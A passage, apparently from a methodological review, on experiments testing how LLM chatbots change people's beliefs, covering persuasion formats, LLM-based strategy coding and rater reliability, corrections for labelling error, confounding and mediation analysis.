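Hackenburg and colleagues say their result contrasts sharply with those of smaller studies. Some of that contrast may arise only because those studies were small, as with *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025). In that experiment, conducted entirely in Hebrew, 200 participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. They then either discussed the questions on Telegram with a person or a GPT-4 bot, or read a paragraph about each question written by a person or the bot.

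People changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to the bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. When a human did the talking and writing, the figures were 23.6% and 21.2%. Havin and Kleinman conclude that the format made no meaningful difference, but each group had only 50 people. Even if all 250 answers in each group were independent, the 95% interval for the bot's 0.8-point difference would run from about 6 points in favour of the paragraphs to nearly 8 points in favour of dialogue. The upper end is a relative advantage of roughly 40%, similar to the one Hackenburg and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

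This comparison had no untreated group either. If many of the changed answers were random, they would make the two formats look more alike than they are.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a study from the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. The 789 participants either discussed their theory with an AI for five turns, talked to the AI about something irrelevant, or read a fact sheet about the attempt. Discussing the theory reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the other two groups combined. After a second attempt on Trump two months later, people who had discussed their theory with the AI were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event.

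Combining the fact sheet and irrelevant chat groups hides whether the dialogue worked better than the fact sheet. If the two groups were the same size and the fact sheet worked exactly as well as the dialogue, half the controls would have moved as far as the treated group. The apparent effect of 0.38 would then be half the dialogue's real effect of 0.76, which is close to the 0.79 in the second of the 2024 debunking experiments. The 0.38 is therefore compatible with a fact sheet that did nothing or one that worked as well as the dialogue.

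The study does offer a different reason to think dialogue might help. Its analysis of the AI's language suggests that the model encouraged critical thinking and caution about what anyone could know yet, as well as rebutting claims. Few facts are available days after an event, so a fact sheet would contain little, but an AI in conversation can still ask people how sure they ought to be.

Combining studies hasn't settled the question either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how persuasive AI and humans were, and found that the gap between them didn't differ significantly between eight comparisons that used single messages and four that used interactive exchanges. But if conversation makes AI and humans more persuasive by the same amount, the gap would stay the same.

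### What a conversation includes

A live dialogue differs from a short text in at least five ways. The AI can tailor its case to the person's reasons, provide more information and answer her objections. She also spends longer on the topic and may feel that someone is there, a feeling researchers call social presence. Researchers need a separate comparison to test the effect of each difference.

| Ingredient | Comparison that would isolate it |
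|---|---|
| Tailoring | A message about the participant's own reasons, or an equally long one about another believer's reasons for the same theory |
| Amount of information | A short message or a long one, both tailored |
| Answers to objections | Replies that respond to what the participant types, or equally informative replies that don't |
| Time | The same message all at once, or in parts with pauses between them |
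| Social presence | The same words on a plain page, or arriving live in a chat window |

Researchers could also test the combined effect of everything except information by comparing the dialogue with a single message that makes the same number of claims. In Study 2, that message would have needed about 44 claims instead of 19. Any remaining difference in belief change could not be due to the number of claims.

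Tailoring has the most evidence so far. Hackenburg and colleagues sometimes gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and in later experiments also personal details such as age and political party. This made the model only 0.43 points more persuasive (0.22 to 0.64). However, these tests took place within conversations, where a model with no advance information can learn a person's reasons as soon as she replies. The result shows that advance information adds little, but tailoring itself could have a larger effect. Tailoring probably also matters more for conspiracy theories, since a rebuttal about shadows does little to persuade someone who doubts the moon landing because of the flag.

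Time and information are hard to separate because longer conversations usually contain more information. But more turns don't always mean more content. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), a trial with parents deciding about HPV vaccination, used two styles of chatbot. The more conversational one had more frequent exchanges but wrote 373 words on average, compared with 821 for the other.

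The same trial shows that longer treatments can lose more participants. About 19% of parents in each chatbot group gave no rating afterwards, compared with 13% of those who received public health materials and 10% of those who received nothing. Making readers spend as long as the parents who talked with a chatbot might even out the dropout, but the readers who stayed might be the more patient ones.

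The evidence on social presence is mostly indirect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites recent large studies in which political messages on video persuaded only slightly better than text, and in which adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations made no difference. Walter's first experiment compared a chatbot that argued for a moderate position on aid to Ukraine with one that discussed the subject while validating whatever the participant thought. People enjoyed and trusted the validating chatbot more, but the arguing one moved them 0.39 scale points closer to the middle. A pleasant conversation about the topic was evidently not enough to moderate people's views, although the validating chatbot wasn't a neutral comparison because it was meant to keep opinions where they were.

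Researchers could test whether it matters that the AI answers a person's own objections by having someone else read the dialogue. Suppose two people doubt the moon landings because of the flag. One talks to the AI, and the other reads the finished transcript. Both see the same claims in the same order, including the claim that a rod held the flag out, but only the first can ask why the photos show no stars and get an answer. None of these experiments made this comparison, and there seems to be no published example with AI dialogues.

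If the person who talked with the AI changed her mind more than the person who read an essay, it could be because the AI answered her objections or because she had to put her thoughts into words. Alavi and colleagues give an example of how the second might work. Their chatbot told a participant that commuters can save over $10,000 a year by using public transport and asked what they would do with the money. The participant chose a new laptop and phone, giving a personal reason for using public transport that an essay could not have supplied.

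Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a third group, whose members type replies to an AI that sends messages from someone else's dialogue regardless of what they write. They would have to express their thoughts but wouldn't get answers to them. However, they would probably notice the AI ignoring them, and their annoyance could make it less persuasive.

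## Classifying persuasive strategies in transcripts

Researchers can tell a chatbot to be warm or to avoid facts, but they have to check the transcripts to find out what it did. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues produced more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, too many for anyone to read. Researchers therefore use strategy coding, which means labelling each message or conversation by the persuasive techniques it uses. An LLM rater, a language model that follows the instructions a human coder would have followed, now does most of the labelling.

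The work has five steps:

1. Choose the unit to label, which can be a single claim, a message, one speaker's turn or a whole conversation.
2. Write a codebook that defines each label and gives rules for doubtful cases.
3. Have people or an LLM rater apply the codebook.
4. Compare the labels with those of human coders, on transcripts that nobody used while writing the instructions.
5. Combine labels that overlap so much that they measure nearly the same thing.

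Three studies did this in quite different ways.

| | Unit | What the label records | LLM rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, strategies | The AI's first message | 16 strategies, each rated none, low, moderate or high | GPT-4o |
| Costello and colleagues, claims | A single claim | One of six types | GPT-4.1 to find the claims, Gemini 3 Flash to sort them |
| Frantzi and colleagues | A whole spoken conversation | Whether the AI used each of six techniques, and in which direction | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
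| Hackenburg and colleagues | A message, with totals for each conversation | The number of fact-checkable claims | GPT-4o |

### Choosing the unit

In their study of conversations about feminism, Frantzi and colleagues had Gemini analyze each transcript sentence by sentence, but the final labels recorded only whether a technique appeared. The AI used validation (enthusiastic praise for the user's insight) at least once in 94% to 99% of conversations, depending on its instructions. A chatbot that praised the user once in ten minutes got the same label as one that did so in every reply, so researchers can't use the labels to test whether more praise goes with more persuasion.

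Rating each message separately shows when the AI used each strategy. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the AI's three messages this way, then analysed only the ratings of the first. The participant hasn't yet argued back at that point, so the AI's approach can't be a reaction to her resistance. But GPT-4o was given the whole conversation when it rated the first message. If the participant wrote "I hadn't thought of that" in the second round, GPT-4o may have rated the evidence in the first message more highly, even though it was instructed to use her replies only as context.

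Single claims are the smallest unit, and a rater can easily miss why one matters. Gemini 3 Flash classified each claim without seeing the conversation it came from. It put one claim, that Kennedy and his accused killer, Lee Harvey Oswald, were taken to the same hospital, in a category for background facts that settle nothing. That is probably right for most people, but the claim would be the most important one in the conversation for someone whose theory depends on the two men having gone to different hospitals.

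### Writing the codebook

The 16 strategies in *Just the Facts* come from a language model. For the 2024 study, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo ten times how it would talk someone out of a conspiracy belief, and kept the strategies that appeared in at least half of its answers. This is a sensible way to find strategies a model might try, but it leaves out anything the model does but doesn't list as a strategy. For example, the list has codes for citing experts and showing patience, but none for sounding confident.

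Frantzi and colleagues built their six techniques from the transcripts themselves. Besides validation, they are:

- evidence, meaning facts or examples that the user hadn't mentioned
- leading questions, which take a premise for granted
- hedging, or cautious and humble wording
- pivoting, which evades a point by moving to a related topic
- reframing, which changes the meaning or supposed cause of what the user said.

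The rater also labels each technique as amplifying if it makes the user's claim seem stronger, or attenuating if it makes the claim seem weaker.

Costello and colleagues also derived the claim types from the data. Their first version had five categories, but it grouped advice about judging evidence with moral and political opinions, and it labelled many broad factual claims as unfalsifiable. They replaced it with 30 subtypes in six categories, which they used to sort about 58,000 claims.

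| Type | What it covers | Example | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific empirical | Checkable facts about events, records or physical evidence | A rod held out the Apollo flag | 47.4% | 37.2% |
| Inferential-logical | What would follow if the theory were true | Thousands of people would have had to keep the secret | 4.1% | 16.4% |
| Meta-epistemic | How to judge evidence | Independent experts should be able to check any proof of alien life | 2.9% | 3.3% |
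| Moral or political | Judgements about justice, power or civic life | Allowing the attack would have been a terrible crime | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Minimal | Definitions and background that settle nothing | A logical fallacy is an error in reasoning | 24.1% | 22.5% |
| General | Statements too vague to check | Governments sometimes hide things for military reasons | 15.2% | 18.9% |

GPT-4.1 was instructed to extract only specific factual claims, but about two fifths of what it extracted in each study was minimal or too vague to check. A conversation with 26 "claims" may contain only a dozen facts that someone could look up. The share of inferential claims was also four times as high in Study 2, where the persuader was GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4, so two models that both argue "with facts" can differ in how much they rely on inference.

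Claim counts from different papers aren't comparable either, so it is safer to compare them only within a study. The baseline conversations in Study 1 averaged about 26 claims, while conversations in the British political experiments averaged 5.6 across all conditions. The models, topics and conversations differed, and so did the instructions for deciding what counts as a claim.

### One reply under two schemes

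Suppose a participant writes that the flag couldn't have waved on the moon because there is no air, and the AI answers in four sentences. The table gives a plausible coding of this invented reply. GPT-4o would rate the whole message once for each strategy, so the middle column shows which sentence would probably lead to each rating.

| Sentence in the AI's reply | Strategies in *Just the Facts* | Technique and direction in the feminism study |
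|---|---|---|
| That's a sharp observation, and the flag does look odd. | Building rapport, common ground | Validation, amplifying |
| A rod along the top edge held it out. | Conflicting evidence, alternative explanation | Evidence, attenuating |
| About 400,000 people worked on Apollo. | Conflicting evidence | Evidence, attenuating |
| Could that many people have kept the secret? | Socratic questioning, critical thinking | Leading question, attenuating |

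The two schemes classify the rod similarly but differ on most of the rest. In the opening sentence, the AI praises the participant and grants that her evidence is real. The *Just the Facts* ratings would record this as friendliness, without showing that the AI had conceded anything. The feminism scheme would record the concession through its direction code, but the direction of validation is often unclear. Frantzi and colleagues point out that praise or hedging that softens a criticism can end up strengthening the user's opinion. They coded the direction a technique seemed to have, but the rater and the researcher agreed on the direction of hedging in only 9 of the 13 test transcripts where both had found it. Separate codes for praise and for conceding a factual point would avoid some of these problems.

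When an AI tells a participant that 400,000 people worked on Apollo, the figure is evidence of how hard it would be to keep a faked moon landing secret. It also makes the AI sound as if it knows a lot about Apollo. Nobody can tell from the transcript which of these affected the participant, so the codebook should let a coder record both.

The last sentence is phrased as a question, but it makes the strongest argument in the reply. Someone counting claims might skip it because it isn't phrased as a claim. If the AI had written "that many people could not have kept the secret", the same argument would have counted as an inferential-logical claim. The feminism scheme still labels the question as attenuating, meaning that it works against her theory. *Just the Facts* counts Socratic questioning mostly towards rapport.

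### Checking the rater against people

Frantzi and colleagues hand-coded 57 of their 452 transcripts, using 38 to refine the AI rater's instructions and 19 to test it. They chose a rater from a different model family than the chatbot because two models from one developer may miss the same things. (Costello and colleagues used one OpenAI model to rate another's strategies, though a Google model sorted the claims.) Across eight codes, the rater agreed with the researcher 92.1% of the time.

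That average hides a problem with codes that are nearly always present. The researcher found one such code, evidence, in 17 of the 19 test transcripts. The rater found it in 16 of those 17 and in both of the other two. They therefore agreed on 16 of the 19 transcripts (84.2%), but a rater that always answered "yes" would have agreed with the researcher on 17.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

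kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For evidence, one coder said "yes" to 17 of the 19 transcripts and the other said "yes" to 18. Coders with those rates would agree on 85.3% of transcripts by chance, so kappa is −0.075. For reframing, both coders said "yes" every time, so agreement was perfect but kappa can't be calculated.

The researchers correctly reply that kappa is unreliable when almost every case gets the same label, and they also report a version that sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives the evidence code a score of 0.68. But the test contained only two conversations without evidence, too few to measure how well the rater recognises them, whatever the formula. The sycophancy code did better, with 94.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.64, but the researcher had coded only one test transcript as free of sycophancy. Including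 more of the rare cases in the test would have helped more than reporting another statistic.

The human coders also disagreed with each other. Of the 19 transcripts, the first coder marked the use of evidence in 17 and hedging in 14, while a second member of the team marked evidence in 14 and hedging in 18. An LLM rater can't match both of them. When two people who know the codebook well differ this much, its definitions probably need work before anyone evaluates the model.

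Hackenburg and colleagues had two professional fact-checkers count the claims in 198 messages. The fact-checkers' average count correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.90). This is a much larger test, and counting claims is probably easier than spotting a pivot. But the correlation would be just as high if GPT-4o consistently found half as many claims as the fact-checkers did, because a correlation measures whether two counts rise and fall together, not whether they are equal.

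The researchers also chose the messages so that their claim counts were spread evenly from zero to ten. This tests the whole range well, but a wide spread raises the correlation. If the counts in ordinary messages varied half as much and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would drop from 0.87 to about 0.66. All 198 messages also came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check didn't cover the later version, which made far more claims when told to use information.

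An easier check is to see whether the labels change when researchers know the text has changed. GPT-4o's ratings passed this test in *Just the Facts*, where the scores for evidence dropped steeply once the AI had instructions to avoid it. This shows that the rater can detect large differences, but not that it can tell a good rebuttal from a slightly better one, which is what matters when researchers compare conversations within the same condition. The rater also seems to have been overconfident, since it could answer "uncertain" but did so for only 14 of its 22,416 ratings of first messages.

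### Combining codes that overlap

An AI that builds rapport usually looks for common ground too, so ratings of the two contain much the same information. Costello and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together and replaces each group with one score. Five components captured 76% of the variation in the 16 ratings.

| Component | Strategies that count most towards it |
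|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | Alternative explanations, inconsistencies and fallacies, conflicting evidence, critical thinking |
| Sources and experts | Expert consensus, credible sources, offering resources |
| Rapport and common ground | Building rapport, common ground, patience, psychological needs, Socratic questioning |
| Stories | Stories and examples, analogies and metaphors |
| Harms and empathy | Discussing harm, encouraging empathy |

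The method groups strategies that tend to occur together, even if they are otherwise unlike. Most people would call Socratic questioning, which examines a belief by asking about it, a form of reasoning, but the method grouped it with rapport because friendlier messages contained more of it. Its correlation with the rapport component is only 0.42, compared with 0.93 for building rapport, but a chatbot that asks sharper questions would still tend to score as warmer in these data.

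A component score can also hide opposite changes in the strategies it combines. The No Facts messages scored higher than the baseline messages on the harms and empathy component. GPT-4o found encouragement of empathy in 91% of the No Facts messages, compared with 54% of the baseline messages, but it found discussion of harm in only 19%, compared with 33%. Someone who read only the component score would wrongly think that the AI had talked more about the harm conspiracy theories do.

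The components depend partly on which conversations are analyzed. The researchers ran the analysis once on all 1,366 usable conversations and again on the 1,174 from participants in the final sample. Four of the components were nearly the same in both runs, with scores that correlated at 0.90 or more. For the stories component the correlation was only 0.51, because Socratic questioning counted more heavily towards it in the second run.

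Across all eight conditions, first messages with more claims got somewhat higher scores for facts and evidence (a correlation of 0.28). Surprisingly, messages with more claims got lower scores within the baseline condition (−0.30). The No Facts messages had few claims and very low scores, and including them is enough to make the overall correlation positive.

The component's name is partly to blame, since the strategies behind it are mostly about rebuttal. A message can earn a high rating with very few facts if it carefully rebuts the waving-flag claim in three steps, and a message that lists a dozen dates and names may never answer the participant. Messages with many specific facts did score higher on sources and experts (0.37 in the baseline). When a study reports that an AI "used more facts", readers need to know whether it counted claims or rated rebuttals, because the two measures point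 in different directions in ordinary debunking conversations.

### Asking participants what persuaded them

Participants can report reactions that coders cannot find in a transcript, such as feeling ignored. After Study 1, Costello and colleagues sorted participants' written explanations with 15 codes, six for praise and nine for criticism. To develop the codes, one author listed themes in the responses, an AI model made its own list from the same responses, and the researchers merged the two. GPT-4o then judged whether each code applied to each response.

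GPT-4o's labels passed a check similar to the one for strategies. It wasn't told which condition an explanation came from, but it found praise for facts and logic in 5.2% of the No Facts explanations and 34.5% of the others. The researchers read some of the odder cases and found recurring mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes counted a mention of evidence as praise when the person had said there wasn't any. It also took "I agree with the AI" to mean that the AI had never disagreed.

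The comparison between persuaded and unpersuaded people has a bigger weakness because the two groups answered different questions. Participants whose belief had fallen explained what they found persuasive, while the rest explained why they weren't persuaded. These questions would produce mostly praise from one group and mostly criticism from the other, whatever had happened in the conversation. GPT-4o's input also included whether the AI had "succeeded" or "failed" with each person, which could have influenced its coding. And the code for facts and logic was broad enough to include a remark that the AI had answered someone's questions, which would count as evidence for an explanation based on interaction.

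These explanations wouldn't be good evidence about causes even if researchers coded them perfectly, because people often don't know why they changed their minds. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and almost all of them denied that position could have mattered.

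A participant swayed by the chatbot's friendliness might likewise write that it gave her good facts, since that is a more respectable reason to give up a belief. In the feminism study, people's ratings of the AI's persuasiveness didn't correspond to how much it changed their views either. Participants' explanations are more useful for learning how a conversation came across and for finding things to vary in the next experiment.

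### How coding errors distort a comparison

Coding errors matter more when they affect strategies unequally. Some strategies are much easier to recognise than others, and this alone can make one look more persuasive.

Suppose that facts and rapport each truly reduce belief by 5 points, and that each is present in half of the transcripts, independently of the other. The rater codes facts with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning it finds 90% of the transcripts that contain facts and correctly clears 90% of those that don't. Out of 100 transcripts, it labels 50 "facts", of which 45 contain facts, and 50 "no facts", of which 5 do. The share of transcripts that contain facts therefore differs between the two groups by 80 percentage points instead of 100, so the apparent effect is 80% of 5 points, or 4 points.

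Rapport is harder to recognise, and the rater scores only 65% on both measures. Rapport is present in 65% of labelled conversations and 35% of unlabelled ones, a difference of 30 percentage points, so its apparent effect is 1.5 points. Facts look more than twice as effective as rapport, although the two are equally effective and the rater has no bias against either.

The general rule, if the errors have nothing to do with how far people moved, is:

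observed difference = true difference × (share of "present" labels that are right + share of "absent" labels that are right − 1)

How common a strategy is matters too. Suppose the rater codes rapport as accurately as facts, at 90%, but the AI is friendly in 95% of conversations. Almost every "present" label is then right, but only about a third of the "absent" labels are, because the warm conversations that the rater mislabeled outnumber the cold ones. The 5-point effect would appear to be only about 1.6 points. Since chatbots are friendly nearly all the time, this may be the more realistic problem.

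Classification errors can also distort the results when an AI tends to use two strategies together, such as facts and rapport. A regression that includes both will attribute part of the less accurately measured strategy's effect to the other. And if the rater can see how the participant reacts, it may label more messages as "evidence" in conversations where the participant seems persuaded, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of evidence rather than shrink it.

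In *Just the Facts*, ratings of evidence were associated with belief change, but ratings of rapport weren't. Unequal coding accuracy could explain part of that difference, but not why the No Facts version reduced belief by so much less than the baseline, since that comparison relies on random assignment and doesn't use the ratings.

### Correcting the errors

If researchers know how often the labels are right, they can apply the rule in reverse to estimate the true effect. In the example, dividing 1.5 points by 0.30 recovers the true effect of 5 points. But the result depends heavily on the accuracy figure. If the rater's sensitivity and specificity were really 60%, the same 1.5 points would imply an effect of 7.5 points, and if they were 70%, an effect of 3.75. An accuracy estimate based on 19 transcripts could easily be off by that much.

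Newer methods combine machine labels for every transcript with hand-coded labels for a random sample. One is called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form it works like this:

corrected estimate = estimate from machine labels, all transcripts + (estimate from human labels − estimate from machine labels, both in the hand-coded sample)

Suppose the estimated effect of rapport across the whole study is 1.5 points using machine labels. In the hand-coded sample, the estimate is 1.2 points using machine labels and 4.6 using human labels. Researchers add the 3.4-point difference to the full-study estimate, which corrects it to 4.9. They don't have to know why the machine makes errors, or assume that the errors are unrelated to the outcome.

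Design-based supervised learning uses the same idea but corrects the individual labels:

corrected label = machine label + (human label − machine label) ÷ probability of being hand-coded

The correction applies only to transcripts in the hand-coded sample, and the others keep their machine label. If people code one conversation in five, each correction is multiplied by five, because it also stands in for four similar conversations that nobody checked. A conversation that the machine labels 1 and a person labels 0 therefore gets a corrected label of 1 − 5, or −4. That number is meaningless for a single conversation, but averaging the corrected labels still gives the right result. When a regression treats the strategy as the cause, the correction has to go into the regression's own equations.

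Both methods require researchers to choose the hand-coded sample at random, with known probabilities. They also assume the human labels are correct, which is hard to defend when two trained coders disagree about hedging in at least a fifth of the test transcripts. And if the machine labels are mostly noise, the corrected estimate will be about as uncertain as one from the hand-coded sample alone.

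In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models. They varied choices that researchers might reasonably make, such as the model and the wording of the prompt, and checked whether the statistical conclusions matched those from human labels. Even with the best models they tested, about one conclusion in three was wrong. Errors were more common when the true effect was small, as it usually is for a persuasive strategy, which might add two or three points. More accurate models led to fewer errors but did not eliminate them. Common statistical corrections were of limited help because they reduced false discoveries but increased missed ones.

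Most of those choices look harmless individually. For the 2024 debunking transcripts, the researchers used one prompt to rate every strategy at once, while for *Just the Facts* they used a separate prompt for each strategy, with shorter definitions. Both approaches are reasonable, but a researcher who tries both after seeing the belief ratings may choose the one that gives neater results, perhaps without noticing. Fixing the rater, the prompt and the unit in advance prevents this, and repeating the analysis with a second rater shows how much the results depended on the first.

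## Getting from coded transcripts to causes

Even if an LLM rater labelled every transcript perfectly, finding that conversations with more facts changed more minds wouldn't show that the facts were the cause, because participants influence how many facts the AI presents. Someone who gives five reasons for thinking the moon landings were staged gives the AI five claims to rebut, while someone who types "I just don't trust NASA" gives it almost nothing to rebut. If people who give their reasons are also more willing to reconsider them, conversations with more facts will show more belief change even if the facts have no effect.

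### How participants shape the evidence

In an invented study, half the participants are open-minded. They explain their theories in detail, draw 12 factual claims from the AI and lower their belief by 15 points. The other half are closed-minded, draw 6 claims and lower their belief by 5 points. Claims have no effect at all in this study, and the open-minded people would have moved 15 points after any serious conversation about their theory. A researcher who has only the transcripts and the ratings would calculate:

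apparent effect of one claim = (15 − 5) ÷ (12 − 6) ≈ 1.7 points

That estimate implies that an AI making ten more claims would reduce belief by another 17 points, when the extra claims would actually have no effect. Open-mindedness is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Recruiting more people would narrow the interval around the estimate but wouldn't correct the error.

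Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose each claim the AI makes lowers belief by a quarter of a point, and the AI makes more claims whenever someone objects. Stubborn people hear 16 claims, which lower their belief by 4 points, and other factors lower it by 1 more. Agreeable people hear only 8 claims, which lower their belief by 2 points, but other factors lower it by 8 more. Belief then falls less in the conversations with more claims (5 points versus 10), even though every claim lowered it.

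Across 1,963 conversations in the debunking studies, Costello and colleagues found that each additional specific, checkable claim was associated with almost no change in belief reduction (−0.003 points, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.09). Yet removing the facts had reduced the AI's effect by about two thirds. The extra claims may have been redundant, or the AI may have made more of them to people who were hard to persuade, and counting claims can't distinguish these possibilities.

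Measuring more about participants helps only if researchers measure the right things at the right time. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italian adults talk with an AI once a week for four weeks. They used machine learning to predict how much people said each conversation had changed their opinion. Participants' backgrounds, personalities and engagement accounted for 34% of the variation, and people who trusted AI more reported more change. But participants rated their trust before each conversation, so from the second week on, their trust could partly result from having found the AI persuasive the week before.

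### A referee's objection

When Lin and colleagues first submitted their election research to *Nature*, it included an experiment with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. They coded the AI's messages for 27 persuasion strategies and found that politeness, factual arguments and personalised replies were associated with more persuasion. In the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee objected that "Simply observing 'the AI used X strategy' is correlational" and asked for experiments that assigned strategies at random.

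Two other reviewers pointed out that the researchers had told the AI to be respectful and fact-based, which makes the correlations harder to interpret. If the AI has much the same instructions in every conversation, the differences in its strategies must come mostly from the candidate, the topic, the participant and chance. Of these, the participant is the most likely confounder.

In reply, Lin and colleagues added the Canadian and Polish experiments, which they called "knock-out" experiments because they prohibited one strategy at a time. The result for facts agreed with the correlation. But telling the AI not to personalise made no significant difference in Poland, even though replies that addressed the voter's own concerns had strongly predicted persuasion in the American transcripts. Lin and colleagues suggest that personalisation may have mattered more in the American election, or that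 the American correlation wasn't causal.

The Polish experiment can't settle which explanation is right. Personalisation didn't strongly predict persuasion in the Polish transcripts either, so the correlation and the experimental result were consistent in Poland. Nobody ran the experiment in America. The Polish estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a loss of several points.

The referee eventually accepted the revision, but another referee had doubts about the new experiments. That referee called one of the no-facts prompts "extremely lobotomizing" because it banned critical thinking along with evidence. The experiments couldn't show which ban caused the drop in persuasion.

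### Splitting an effect into paths

Mediation analysis is an attempt to find out. It estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through each mediator. In the example of the dentist's text message, the first path runs from the text to remembering the appointment, and the second from remembering to turning up:

indirect effect = effect of treatment on mediator × effect of mediator on outcome

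If the text makes an extra 20% of patients remember, and remembering raises the chance of turning up by 50 percentage points, the indirect effect is 0.2 × 50, or 10 percentage points. The rest of the text's total effect is its direct effect, which must work in some other way, such as by making patients feel guilty about cancelling.

Choosing at random which patients get the texts protects only the estimate of the first path. Patients who remember their appointments may be well-organised people who would have turned up anyway, in which case the 50-point estimate is too high.

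In *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) set out two conditions for the calculation to work. First, the treatment must be as good as random, which assigning it by coin toss guarantees. Second, among people with the same treatment and the same measured background, the mediator must also be as good as random. In a debunking study, this means that nothing unmeasured can affect both the AI's use of facts and the participant's change of mind. Randomly assigning the treatment doesn't guarantee this second condition, and researchers can't test it with the data they have.

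Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?*, argued that psychologists were drawing conclusions about mediation far too easily. They warned about confounding and about effects that differ between people. Suppose a prompt adds 10 claims to conversations with half the participants, whose beliefs don't respond to claims. It adds none for the other half, whose beliefs would move 1 point per claim. On average, the prompt adds 5 claims and each claim moves beliefs by half a point. Multiplying these averages gives an indirect effect of 2.5 points, but the true indirect effect is zero for everyone.

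They recommended manipulating the mediator directly but warned that this is also difficult, because an intervention aimed at one mediator often changes others. The Just-the-Facts prompt, for example, changed rapport.

### Five strategies as mediators

Costello and colleagues ran a mediation analysis on 658 conversations from the four Study 1 conditions in which the AI's instructions differed. They treated the five strategy scores as mediators. The table gives the results for No Facts compared with the baseline. The third column of numbers is the product of the first two.

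| Strategy in the AI's first message | Change under No Facts (SDs) | Belief reduction per SD, in points (95% interval) | Indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and reasoned rebuttal | −2.28 | 4.85 (2.29 to 7.25) | −11.1 |
| Citing sources and experts | −0.97 | 3.24 (1.39 to 5.20) | −3.1 |
| Rapport and common ground | +0.16 | −0.11 (−2.19 to 1.86) | 0.0 |
| Stories, metaphors and examples | +1.30 | −1.09 (−2.85 to 0.78) | −1.4 |
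| Harms and empathy | +0.38 | −0.83 (−2.61 to 0.92) | −0.3 |

(The changes differ somewhat from those reported earlier for the same conditions because the researchers recalculated the scores on a different set of conversations.)

The middle column shows the second path. It compares conversations in which the AI had the same instructions and scored alike on the other four strategies. Belief fell by 4.85 points more when the first message scored one standard deviation higher on rebuttal. Sources and experts also had a clear association with belief change, but the other three strategies did not. The advantage of rebuttal over those three is statistically solid. The advantage of sources over rapport is weaker, and it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

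An estimate near zero for rapport doesn't rule out a modest effect on persuasion. In this analysis, the Just-the-Facts instructions lowered rapport by 1.33 SDs. If the true effect of rapport were at the top of the interval, 1.86 points per SD, that drop would have reduced persuasion by about 2.5 points.

A bigger difficulty is that the five indirect effects in the last column add up to −16.0 points, but No Facts reduced belief by only 8.1 points less than the baseline in these conversations. The difference implies a direct effect of +7.9 points (−0.3 to 15.9). Taken literally, this means that banning facts made the AI a good deal more persuasive in some way that the five scores didn't measure, which is hard to believe.

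More likely, 4.85 points per SD is the wrong figure for this purpose. It comes from differences between messages that the AI wrote under the same instructions, and No Facts messages scored 2.28 SDs below the baseline, well outside the usual range of those differences. This is like using a study of pupils who sleep seven to nine hours a night to predict how one would do after no sleep. Confounding could also have made the figure too high. Costello and colleagues note the extrapolation and that they measured the strategies rather than randomising them. They conclude that the associations are "consistent with mediation but do not demonstrate it". For the same reasons, rebuttal's 69% share of the summed indirect effects doesn't mean that rebuttal produced 69% of the AI's effect.

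### How much confounding it would take

Imai and colleagues proposed a way to judge how fragile such a result is, which is to work out how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain it away. The coefficient for rebuttal and its standard error imply a partial correlation of about 0.15 between rebuttal and belief change. A confounder could produce that by itself if

its correlation with rebuttal × its correlation with belief change ≈ 0.15

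A trait that correlated at about 0.4 with both would be enough.

Open-mindedness was the explanation in the invented study, and there is some real evidence about it. Costello and colleagues examined participants from the first 2024 experiment who had completed a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to revise beliefs in the light of evidence. The dialogue's effect was 3.7 points larger (0.5 to 7.0) for each standard deviation higher that participants scored. They answered the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded may have influenced their answers.

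Belief change in Study 1 had a standard deviation of about 21 points, so 3.7 points corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.18. For open-mindedness alone to explain the rebuttal result, it would therefore have to correlate at more than 0.8 with how thoroughly the AI rebutted people in its first message, which seems far too high. Open-mindedness could still account for part of the association, and several such traits together could account for most of it.

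### What coding the first message fixes

Costello and colleagues used only the AI's first message, so the AI couldn't be reacting to the participant's resistance or agreement. This removes one of the worst sources of confounding in transcripts.

The AI had already read each participant's theory, reasons and belief rating, and its first messages reflect this. Participants whose initial belief was 30 points higher received first messages that scored about 0.2 SDs lower on rebuttal. The analysis adjusts for initial belief, but not for which theory people named or how well they explained it, and both could matter. Belief fell by different amounts for different theories. The share of specific factual claims in the AI's messages was also 13 percentage points lower for beliefs too vague to check than for clearly false ones. If vague beliefs are also harder to change, facts would look more effective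 than they are.

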